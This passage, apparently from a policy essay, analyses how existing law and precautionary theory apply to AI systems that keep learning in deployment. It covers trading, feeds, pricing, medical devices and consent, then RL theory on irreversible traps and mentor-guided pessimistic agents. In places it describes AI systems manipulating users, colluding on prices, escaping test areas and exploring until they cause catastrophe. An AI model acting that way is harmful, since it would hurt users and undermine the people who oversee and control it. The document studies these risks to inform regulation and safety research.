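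The EU has applied detailed rules to trading algorithms since January 2018. Before a firm releases an algorithm or makes a "substantial update", it must test the software away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders, positions and markets. While the algorithm trades, controls must stop orders with the wrong price or size, and staff must watch for alerts, which must appear within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once with a "kill" function, and exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. The firm must record each material change, including who made it and who approved it, and review its systems every year.

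The rules on updates are poorly suited to continuous learning. If a policy adjusts itself after every trade, no person makes the change, and each adjustment may be too small to count as substantial. An algorithm that learned to increase its usual order size by 1% a day would double it in 70 days. A firm could catch this gradual change by comparing the current policy with the last one a person authorised, instead of with yesterday's.

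The limits on orders and the kill function do not have this weakness, because they work the same way whether a programmer or a learning algorithm produced the order. Trading is therefore somewhat better regulated for online RL than Lambert's remarks suggest. But each firm's limits protect only against that firm's own mistakes, and only the exchange's power to halt the market addresses a crash that many algorithms cause together.

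### Feeds and prices

The EU's Digital Services Act places its main duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess risks, such as harm to public health, elections or children, every year and before releasing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. While a feed is running, they must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer a version that does not rely on profiling. An independent auditor checks compliance each year, and the European Commission can demand explanations of the algorithms and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

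The Act applies to harm from a feed even if nobody programmed the behaviour that caused it, but it is weaker on updates. A recommender that learns a new strategy from users' clicks has not obviously gained a new function, so a system that updates daily could go through 365 versions between annual assessments. Approved outside researchers can request data to study these risks, which might help them notice a new strategy, but they cannot make a platform compare live learning with a fixed policy.

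Pricing law contains even less about updates. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A separate New York law restricts software that coordinates rents between landlords. A California law, enforced since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, if the algorithm draws on competitors' data. It also prohibits pressuring another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

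These laws target the use of personal data and coordination through shared software. Antitrust law in the United States and the EU also generally requires agreement or coordination between firms. If two shops' separate programs learned to keep prices high, as in the pricing experiments, a prosecutor would struggle to identify an agreement, and both shops could raise prices without breaking the law.

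### An insulin system and a shop, update by update

Two hypothetical examples are an insulin-dosing system that updates every week under an FDA plan and a pricing system that updates every hour at a shop in New York or California. The shop developed its own software and does not coordinate with competitors.

| | Insulin dosing | Shop prices |
|---|---|---|
| Updates a year | 52 | 8,760 |
| Before the first release | The FDA reviews the device and its change plan | No approval |
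| Before each update | The manufacturer runs the tests in the plan | No test required |
| While a version is in use | The device must stay within its authorised use | In New York, a notice if personal data affect the price |
| After a harmful change | The manufacturer reports serious injuries, and a change outside the plan needs a new application | A lawsuit, if the shop has broken a consumer or antitrust law |

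Suppose the insulin plan lets the system change its dosing formula by up to 10% and requires that patients in tests spend less than 4% of their time with low blood sugar. In week 9, the system proposes a 14% larger evening dose. The manufacturer must reject it or apply to the FDA. In week 20, the system proposes an 8% increase, but patients in the tests spend 4.6% of their time with low blood sugar, so the plan doesn't allow that change either.

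The plan must also specify what the 10% is measured against. If each version may differ by 10% from the one before, eight 10% increases would more than double the dose. If the limit is measured against the version the FDA authorised, the dose can't rise more than 10% above that version's dose without a new application. A plan for a system that keeps learning needs the second limit, because small permitted changes can add up to one that nobody would have approved.

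The shop's system might learn over a month that competitors match every price cut, and settle on prices 10% higher than before. No authority would have examined any of the roughly 720 updates. The shop also would not have to display New York's notice if the system uses no personal data. The law does limit some learned prices. California, for example, generally forbids sellers to raise the price of many essential goods by more than 10% after officials declare an emergency. Like an order limit in trading, this cap applies however the seller arrived at the price.

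The contrast would be less clear in Europe. The shop's pricing system is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, although EU consumer law requires sellers to tell customers when an automated system personalises a price. The insulin system would be high-risk from August 2028, but Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the Act and medical device law fit together for devices that keep learning. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including those on feedback loops, where product law gives equal protection.

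It is reasonable to regulate insulin dosing more strictly than grocery pricing, since an overdose can kill within hours and a shopper can often go elsewhere. But a shop's freedom to let its pricing system keep learning is poor evidence that the learning is safe. Shops have that freedom mainly because lawmakers wrote pricing rules for agreements between people.

### Why a university needs consent and a company usually does not

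Most of these regimes regulate products or markets. A separate body of law protects people in experiments, and it is relevant because online RL, by design, runs experiments on people. In the United States, federal rules require an ethics board to review most government-funded research on people, and normally require participants' informed consent. Many universities apply similar standards to their other studies. The rules define research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so they usually don't cover a company's private tests of which feed keeps people reading. Medical companies are an important exception, because the FDA's rules on clinical trials apply regardless of who funds the trial.

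Facebook's emotional contagion study made this difference notorious. For a week in January 2012, the company reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users. In 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words themselves, about one fewer per thousand. Nobody had asked the users for permission, but the researchers treated their acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as consent.

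Cornell University's ethics board had decided that the study was outside its programme, because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In a later expression of concern, the journal said that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. A university running the same experiment with federal money would have needed ethics review, and either consent or a formal waiver.

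Gilbert and colleagues cite Facebook's study and argue that any use of RL implicitly involves experiments on people, but that technology companies escape the ethical standards for such experiments. A system that explores makes these experiments routine. The imaginary video app would make 100,000 exploratory decisions a day, so in a week it would make about as many experimental choices as there were people in Facebook's study.

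In a 2016 paper on "autonomous experimentation", Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas and colleagues argued that these systems raise problems that ordinary company experiments do not, and that some common remedies may not work on them. In a conventional trial, a researcher chooses the treatments and can describe them to participants and an ethics board. A learning system chooses each experiment based on the results of the last, so nobody can list all the experiments in advance. It may also concentrate its experiments on the people it has the least data on, who then bear more of the risk.

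Consent can still work if people agree to limits instead of particular actions. A patient could agree to doses within 10% of the standard one, provided a doctor can intervene and the patient can return to a fixed version of the system at any time. Consent buried in terms of service, with no alternative except to leave, should count for much less. US rules already let ethics boards waive consent for some research with minimal risk, so a company would not need a signature before testing the colour of a button.

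The AI Act has stricter rules for testing high-risk systems on people before release. Outside a regulator's supervised test programme, a provider generally needs an approved plan and the participants' informed consent. The test may normally last up to six months, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules roughly cover consent and reversibility, the two considerations missing from Lambert's criteria. Once the system is on sale, the Act does not require the same consent for learning within pre-determined limits, even though that learning may involve similar experiments.

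Products that are not high-risk have no equivalent route. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the Act's research exemption covers a live A/B test of an updated model, because the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. He warns that treating every such test as a release would burden developers, while exempting them all would weaken the Act.

Consent should therefore be a criterion alongside Lambert's three. It should carry the most weight when the person who agrees is the one at risk and can refuse without losing an important service.

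### Coverage matters more than the number of rules

The third criterion should measure whether regulation covers the ways learning changes a system. A regulator could rate an application safe on this criterion only if someone independent of the operator can limit what the system may learn to do, find out when it exceeds the limit, and stop it.

By this standard, insulin dosing under an FDA plan does well. Trading does well on limits and emergency stops but poorly on gradual changes. The largest social feeds have auditors, but much of the learning happens between audits. The shop's pricing system has almost no independent check. How well hiring systems in the EU do will depend on how broadly providers may define the changes they approve themselves.

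The worst case is a dangerous domain where the rules cover only the first version of a system. A patient who trusts a device because a regulator approved it has no way of knowing that it now follows a policy the regulator never considered.

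## Is ignorance itself a reason for caution?

A regulator usually has to decide whether a system may learn in public before anyone knows what it will learn. Lambert's question "is not knowing risky?" is about this decision. If ignorance counts against a system, the regulator can restrict it without evidence of harm; otherwise the regulator has to let it run and wait for the evidence. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued about the same choice for decades, mostly over chemicals, medicines and the climate.

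### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but cannot give them meaningful probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

The power grid comes closest to risk, because an operator with long records of a type of line can estimate how often such lines trip at a given load. Sepsis treatment is a case of uncertainty. A patient who receives an untried combination of doses will either live or die, but doctors cannot say how likely each outcome is. The hypothetical freeway controller is a case of ignorance, because nobody who installed it had thought of diesel vehicles on Emeryville's residential streets.

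Under risk, the usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. People who don't know the probabilities sometimes use the same method by treating every outcome as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how they list the outcomes. With the two outcomes "lives" and "dies", the sepsis patient's chance of death comes out as 50%. It rises to 67% if the list splits "dies" into death from heart failure and death from kidney failure. Under ignorance, some possible outcomes are also missing from the list.

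Another response is to concentrate on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* finds two grounds for doing so. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear. The other is risk avoidance, or giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are clear. Suppose one dosing system harms 1 patient in 1,000, and another harms somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. An ambiguity-averse regulator would treat the second system as if it harmed 1 in 100, and prefer the first. Risk avoidance alone gives no reason to penalise the second system for its unclear record, so of these two attitudes, only ambiguity aversion makes ignorance itself a reason for caution.

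### The weak and strong forms of precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting without full knowledge, with roots in German environmental policy of the 1970s. Its best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, which forbids states to use "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The drafters had good reason to worry about delay. For example, regulators had disregarded the dangers of asbestos because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease.

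The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity, who must show that it is safe. A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on this rule in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. Some versions go further and forbid the activity until scientific evidence shows that it will do no damage.

The weak form of the precautionary principle rules out one argument against restricting online RL, but it does not require any particular restriction. A video platform could not defeat a proposed limit on live learning just by pointing out that nobody has proved live learning harmful. But a legislature could accept the principle and still reject the limit because it costs too much.

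In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak form of the principle and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. By this standard, the simulated recommenders that learned to manipulate simulated users would justify research on real platforms, but controls would require evidence that real recommenders also manipulate users.

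Sunstein also reports four versions of the principle from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The last column of the table applies them to a system that learns drug doses on patients.

| Version | General rule | Effect on the dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Regulators may act without scientific certainty | A health authority may limit live learning before anyone proves it harmful |
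| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level where people have found or predicted harm | The system may vary doses only well inside the range doctors consider safe |
| Best available technology | Require the best safeguards unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | The hospital must install independent dose limits and alarms |
| Prohibition | Ban the activity unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | The system may not learn on patients until its maker shows this |

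Toxicologists use a margin of safety when they divide the exposure that animals tolerate by a factor, usually 100, to set an acceptable level for people. The cooling system's fixed limits on its actions work similarly. Lambert's ban is closest to the fourth version.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* applies the principle to AI and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate it. The paper relies on the principle's standing in environmental law, where some scholars think it has become binding custom. But a scholarly work the paper quotes in support leaves open what the principle requires in a particular case, so a state could accept the obligation and respond with a reporting duty instead of a ban.

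### Why the strong form can forbid everything

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from untested drugs but also denies them drugs that would have saved their lives. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in tap water may make the water so expensive that people switch to private wells, which can contain more arsenic.

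The dosing system raises the same difficulty. An experimental dose may kill someone if the system learns on patients, but if the law forbids it to learn, patients may die from doses that learning could have improved. A rule against every possible threat to health forbids both options, so the hospital can't use it to choose between them.

Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. For example, a death from an exploratory dose would appear in an incident report, but nobody could name the patients whom better dosing would have saved.

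The precautionary principle can be used to support opposite conclusions. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI (2026)* argues that the law should give advanced AI systems a limited form of legal agency because nobody can rule out that they have morally relevant interests. An opponent could use the same principle to reject the proposal, on the grounds that granting machines legal agency has unknown dangers too.

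Defenders of precaution answer that most versions of the principle cover only serious threats, and that regulating and not regulating are seldom equally dangerous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that often governments had imposed no regulation at all. In other cases they had taken mild, easily reversed measures, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This reply works well for a video app, whose users lose little if its recommendations improve more slowly, but less well for medicine, where regulating and not regulating can both cause deaths.

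### When to choose the best worst case

Maximin is a rule that selects the option with the best worst outcome. It can be far too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first and gives up the chance of 15 to avoid losing a single point. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that precaution should follow maximin only under four conditions:

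1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic threats.

Suppose a utility has a fixed controller that works, but wants to let a new one experiment on the national grid to try to cut costs by 2%. Nobody can say how likely an untried series of actions is to cause a national blackout. A blackout would be unacceptable and could realistically happen, and a 2% saving matters little by comparison. All four conditions hold, so the utility should keep the fixed controller. If reliable fail-safes ruled out a blackout, the third condition would no longer hold and the utility could let the new controller learn.

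The dosing system fails the second condition because it could save lives, so Gardiner's rule does not apply to it. The rule also requires maximin to guarantee an acceptable minimum. Freezing the video app would not guarantee one, because a recommender that has stopped learning can keep manipulating people in the way it learned before.

Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. Many other rules would also rule out experiments on a national grid if there were so little to gain. The conditions do not help a regulator decide what to do when precaution requires large sacrifices, which is when people disagree.

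### Precautions that don't forbid themselves

Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template with three parts: a harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. He says the precaution should be proportional to the threat, and he divides proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

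One version of the template would ban live learning wherever it might cause irreversible harm. For the dosing system, this version fails the consistency test, because a ban might also cause irreversible harm by keeping patients on worse doses. A second version would require scientific evidence of irreversible harm before restricting learning, and would then limit the system to doses that doctors already use. There is plenty of evidence that overdoses kill, and without similar evidence that the limit would kill patients, this version passes the consistency test. Steel's approach therefore lets the dosing system learn within that limit.

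A ban on live learning in the video app could pass the consistency test, since slower improvement in recommendations is unlikely to do irreversible harm. But that matters only if the ban would reduce manipulation. If the frozen policy would manipulate people just as much, the regulator should require a different reward instead.

Whether the precautionary principle supports Cohen's ban on capable long-term planners depends on how much evidence of danger the principle requires. If any possible catastrophe is enough, the principle could also count against the ban, because the ban might delay the cure for a deadly disease. Supporters of the ban therefore need evidence that loss of control is the more plausible danger.

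It is difficult to decide how much evidence should be required before restricting online RL. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness (2026)* describes this problem for rules that would protect any AI system whose probability of being sentient is above a threshold. Estimates of that probability are so uncertain that people often cannot tell which side of the threshold a system is on. A rule that restricted online RL above a 1% chance of catastrophe would have the same problem. A rule based on specific evidence, such as a controlled trial that found the harm, would be easier to apply.

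The EU's AI Act sorts systems into tiers to make its requirements proportional to risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act (2026)* lists four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk, with heavier duties in the higher ones. This approach can work, but a regulator still needs a way to choose a tier for a system whose effects nobody knows.

A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two further doubts. The first is that Steel applies precaution to the science, to the choice of decision rule and to the decision itself, so a regulator could count the same harm two or three times. The second is that he leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague, and seems to call damage irreversible if recovery merely takes a long time.

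Giving catastrophe absolute priority would not solve the problem. A rule that rejected every action with some chance of catastrophe could forbid a hospital's dosing system over a one-in-a-trillion danger, however many lives the system saved. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves results that show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

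### What waiting is worth

Economists have a different argument for caution, which does not require any special fear of bad outcomes. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced quasi-option value, the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with land that an owner can develop now or later. An owner who preserves the land can still build after learning that development is worthwhile, but one who builds first cannot restore the land after learning that it was more valuable untouched.

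Suppose a company wants to launch a learning system that is equally likely to produce a gain of 10 or an irreversible loss of 8, counting the effects on everyone. If the company waits one period, it will find out which outcome to expect and can cancel a bad launch. Gains that come one period later count for only 90% as much. The table also shows what happens if the company can undo a bad launch at a total loss of 0.5.

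| Choice | If the system is good | If the system is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, with no way back | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Launch now, with a way back | 10 | −0.5 | 4.75 |

Waiting is worth 3.5 more than the irreversible launch, but a company that considered only the launch would go ahead because its expected value is positive. If the company can undo the launch cheaply, its best option is to launch at once.

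Assuming even odds is as questionable here as it was for the sepsis patient, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If the chance of a good system is p, the irreversible launch is worth 10p − 8(1 − p) and waiting is worth 9p. Waiting is better unless p is above 8/9, or about 89%. If the launch can be reversed with little loss, launching now is better whenever p is above one third. A regulator who can say only that p is between 40% and 80% should therefore wait if the launch is irreversible and launch now if it can be reversed with little loss.

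The calculation also works without an exact definition of "irreversible". At even odds, launching now is better than waiting as long as the loss from undoing a mistake is less than 1. If users of a feed have followed hundreds of new accounts by the time the operator withdraws a bad policy, that loss may be well above 1, even though the damage isn't strictly permanent.

Waiting also differs from a permanent ban, which is worth 0 in either case. Maximin ranks the two equally, because the worst result of each is 0. Another rule, minimax regret, ranks choices by how far each could fall short of the best one available. Waiting could fall short by 1, because the company loses a period's gains if the system turns out to be good. A ban could fall short by 10 and an irreversible launch by 8. Minimax regret therefore ranks a temporary restriction above both.

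Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient while regulators wait for better evidence. In the example, delay reduces the gain by only a tenth. If it reduced the gain by more than 80%, the irreversible launch would be the better choice.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The value of waiting comes entirely from what people learn in the meantime. The OECD gives three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to gather new information. Fisher likewise writes that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker is assumed to learn by waiting.

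If the company in the example learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same gamble a period later. That gamble would be worth 0.9, compared with 1 for launching now, so the company should launch at once. Learning raises the value of waiting from 0.9 to 4.5, a gain of 3.6. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates this value of learning from the net value of waiting, which is 3.5 here because the company gives up a launch worth 1. The difference matters for regulation because a moratorium without research has the drawbacks of delay without the benefit of learning.

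The main argument against keeping a system offline is that some facts about it appear only in use. Doctors, for example, discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. A platform cannot find out from old logs how creators will respond to a ranking rule that nobody has used. Five more years of offline study may leave the regulator no better informed about such questions.

Research can justify a delay, however, even if it doesn't settle the question. Suppose simulation and work with logs give the company a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the system is good or bad. If the company launches only after a favourable forecast, waiting is worth 2.88. Waiting is still worth more than the irreversible launch if the forecast is right 60% of the time, but not if it is right 55% of the time.

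### Small pilots and effects that need scale

A pilot can teach a company things it wouldn't learn by waiting. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he expected offline RL to lead to the question of how to safely collect the minimum necessary data. In the example, suppose the company tries the system on 1% of users for one period. The pilot gains 0.1 if the system is good and loses 0.08 if it is bad, and the company learns which it has in both cases. The whole plan is worth about 4.51. If the company would learn nothing just by waiting, the pilot is far better than waiting or launching.

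Precautionary theory supports this approach. The economist Alan Randall wants a precaution to both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more evidence it is likely to produce, the less evidence of danger a regulator should need before requiring it. By this reasoning, a regulator could require a pilot on a mere suspicion of harm but would need a stronger case for an indefinite ban.

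The phone-prompt trials were close to ideal pilots, because they were small and an unwelcome message did no lasting damage. A pilot of a dosing system would also need strict dose limits, because even a small trial can kill someone.

A small pilot can't reveal harm that appears only at scale. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, named interactions between many agents as one source of such harm. A pilot with 10 self-driving cars has 45 pairs of cars that could affect each other, while a fleet of 1,000 has 499,500. The pilot contains 1% of the cars but less than 0.01% of the pairs. If the danger comes from how the cars react to each other, a successful pilot is weak evidence that the fleet will be safe.

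Gradual expansion helps if the harm grows steadily, but some effects appear only above a threshold. Suppose video creators start to change their work once a new policy controls 30% of viewing. Trials at 1%, 5% and 20% would look safe, and the operator would discover the problem only after moving to 50%. By then, the change would affect everyone who watches those creators.

A better design, already suggested for video platforms, is to reach full scale in a small place. An operator could put all its cars in one town instead of a few in each of a hundred towns, and residents would soon find out whether they could still walk on the quiet streets.

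This design doesn't work for global markets, since towns don't have separate stock exchanges. It also fails for an agent that might escape the test area. Even a pilot with one such agent could do irreversible harm if one escape is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Who should have to prove what

Expected values don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose the company receives the gain of 10, while the public suffers any loss of 8. Launching now is worth 5 to the company and waiting is worth 4.5, so it will launch. But launching now is worth only 1 to society as a whole, while waiting is still worth 4.5. The company would prefer to wait if it had to bear more than an eighth of the loss.

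A company that bears none of the loss also has no reason to investigate, because bad news would not make the launch less profitable for it. This is a strong argument for placing at least part of the burden of proof on the operator, who in online RL is often the only one able to produce information about the risks. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the precautionary principle because it makes clear to firms that they should research the risks of what they do. Even Sunstein cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's point that the proponent is best placed to produce the information.

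Who is exposed to the risk also matters morally. The philosopher Simon Caney objects to gambling with the climate partly because those who create the risk get almost all the benefits, while others bear it. Sven Ove Hansson criticises cost-benefit analysis for adding up gains and losses regardless of who has them and whether they agreed. According to Steel, precautionary cases typically involve an influential party that gains soon from an activity whose harm is uncertain or far away. A trading firm whose program learns in a live market fits this description, and the people exposed include savers who have never heard of the firm.

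Demanding complete proof of safety would go too far. Even to show with 95% confidence that a policy does fatal harm less than once in 100,000 uses, an operator needs about 300,000 trials without a death, and it cannot run them on the public if the law forbids the first one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual demand is that the operator show safety to a set standard short of certainty.

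The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri would divide the burden of proof. Those who want a restriction would have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the operator would have to supply information about the activity before getting approval. For online RL, critics could meet their burden by describing a plausible mechanism for harm and citing either a simulation or a past incident. The operator would then have to show that the worst credible result is tolerable, or propose a pilot to test whether it is.

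The burden should be lighter when the people at risk also benefit and have agreed to take part. A patient who gets better doses from a learning system may reasonably accept some danger that a pedestrian would not accept for someone else's taxi ride. Cursor's users fall in between, since they benefit from the learning but their customers bear some of the risk.

Who judges the evidence also matters. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, describes the EU's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle. Yet providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. Where the public bears the losses, someone other than the operator should decide whether the operator has met the burden of proof.

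## What theory shows about exploring where mistakes cannot be undone

Most mathematical guarantees in RL assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. An early error then does limited harm, which hardly matters over a long enough run. The argument for delaying an irreversible launch concerned a single decision, but a system that keeps exploring in a live setting takes a similar risk thousands of times.

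### Regret and traps

Researchers measure learning by regret, the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learner. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions T, so its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret is 2√T, the average is 0.2 after 100 decisions and 0.002 after a million.

A single bad state can break a guarantee that regret will grow more slowly than time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time. In the paper's example, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every round, and action *b* sends the agent permanently to a state where the reward is 0. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by acting, so every algorithm fails in at least one of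 them.

Suppose a controller has one safe action that earns 1 a round and 100 untried actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being a trap. If it tries them all, its chance of avoiding every trap is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its expected loss is about 6,300 over 10,000 rounds and 63,000 over 100,000 rounds. If each trap instead took away only 10 rounds' reward, the expected loss would be 10 over either period.

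The controller's chance of avoiding a trap depends on whether the actions' risks are independent. If there were a 1% chance that all 100 actions were traps and a 99% chance that none were, the controller would avoid a trap 99% of the time. An operator who knows only the risk of each action can't tell whether the risks are independent.

Researchers usually avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming either that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone resets it after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that an agent in a trap then counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad. These assumptions suit a video game, but Kosoy warns that algorithms designed this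 way, with a phase of random exploration, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### What happens if an agent never stops exploring

Michael Cohen, who later argued for a ban on capable long-term planners, helped to prove a more general result. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies "asymptotically optimal" agents. In any world that a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward must eventually approach the best available from its current position. This is a modest standard, since an agent caught in a trap meets it by getting as much reward as it still can there.

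The theorem assumes that nothing the agent can do in the real world brings almost maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The event could be a blackout, for example, or the agent's own destruction. In the second case, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself.

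The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to try some plan, but gives up after *n* attempts.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more attempt brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it can't give up on the plan. It must try every such plan infinitely often.
4. If the plan causes the event with probability at least ε each time, the chance of avoiding the event over *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

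The last step is the 100-action calculation continued without end.

The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary products, because they are not designed to do well in every possible world. It also gives no timetable, and an operator can switch off exploration or remove dangerous actions. "Incapacitated" can even describe a harmless system, such as a chess program that has no way to destroy itself.

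Suppose a controller explores at a constant rate by picking one of its 10 actions at random in 5% of its decisions, so it explores any particular action with probability 0.005. If three specific actions in a row cause a blackout, and the controller would never otherwise choose them, the chance of starting that sequence at any given decision is 0.005³, or 1 in 8 million. This would happen about once in 76 years if the controller made one decision every five minutes, but about every nine days if it made ten a second.

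An agent that weighs the benefits of exploring against the drawbacks may stop exploring, in which case the theorem does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it may give 0 forever. Testing the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 still gives no reward, the chance that the action ever will is only about 1%, and the agent does better to stop trying it.

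Stopping exploration can also be a mistake. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes how an agent with a fixed pessimistic rule can get stuck choosing a safe action that reveals nothing new. Its beliefs stay the same, so it keeps making the same choice. If the action it avoids is better, its regret grows in proportion to time, just as it would in a trap.

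### Pessimism with a mentor

One solution is to leave the dangerous exploring to a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy. The agent assigns a probability to each of its possible models of the world, then collects the most probable ones until they cover a share β of the total, such as 95%. It applies maximin to these models, choosing the policy whose worst result across them is best.

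The agent is likely to defer to the mentor when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, and it always defers when that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero.

Their safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers can't define or recognise that event. The agent's models include a "doom" model, which is identical to the real world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Nothing the agent observes before the event can distinguish this model from the truth. As long as the model stays in the pessimistic set, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

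The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gave the doom model at the start. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. A β of 0.99999 gives a bound of 1%. Protection against an event that the agent initially considers very unlikely therefore requires extreme pessimism, which probably means deferring a lot at first.

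The mentor doesn't have to be an expert or be able to spot a dangerous plan, but must not cause the catastrophe. The agent's models must include one that correctly describes the real world, and the catastrophe must be simple enough for those models to represent. The general version of the agent would take far too much computation to build, and the proof does not show how soon the agent would stop needing help.

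Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, on a simulated 10-by-10 grid with rewards and permanent traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Even in theory, Mentee is safe only when it is exploring. It could still enter a trap while following a plan it wrongly believes is best.

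Later work weakens some of these requirements. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) presents a simpler pessimistic agent and proves how fast it converges. Its mentors need to know only one safe action rather than every dangerous one, and they intervene less often over time.

### How often the agent must ask

Kosoy gives a more specific answer for small problems. The advisor the agent consults must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. If the agent looks about H decisions ahead, its regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of times it consults the advisor grows roughly as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million decisions requires about 100 consultations. However, the agent must start with a finite list of possible worlds that includes the real one, and the constants grow quickly with the length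 of that list.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use the list of worlds. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and they multiply these probabilities to get the chance of surviving the whole run. This standard is demanding because even if every decision is 99.99% safe, the chance of surviving 100,000 of them is only about 0.005%.

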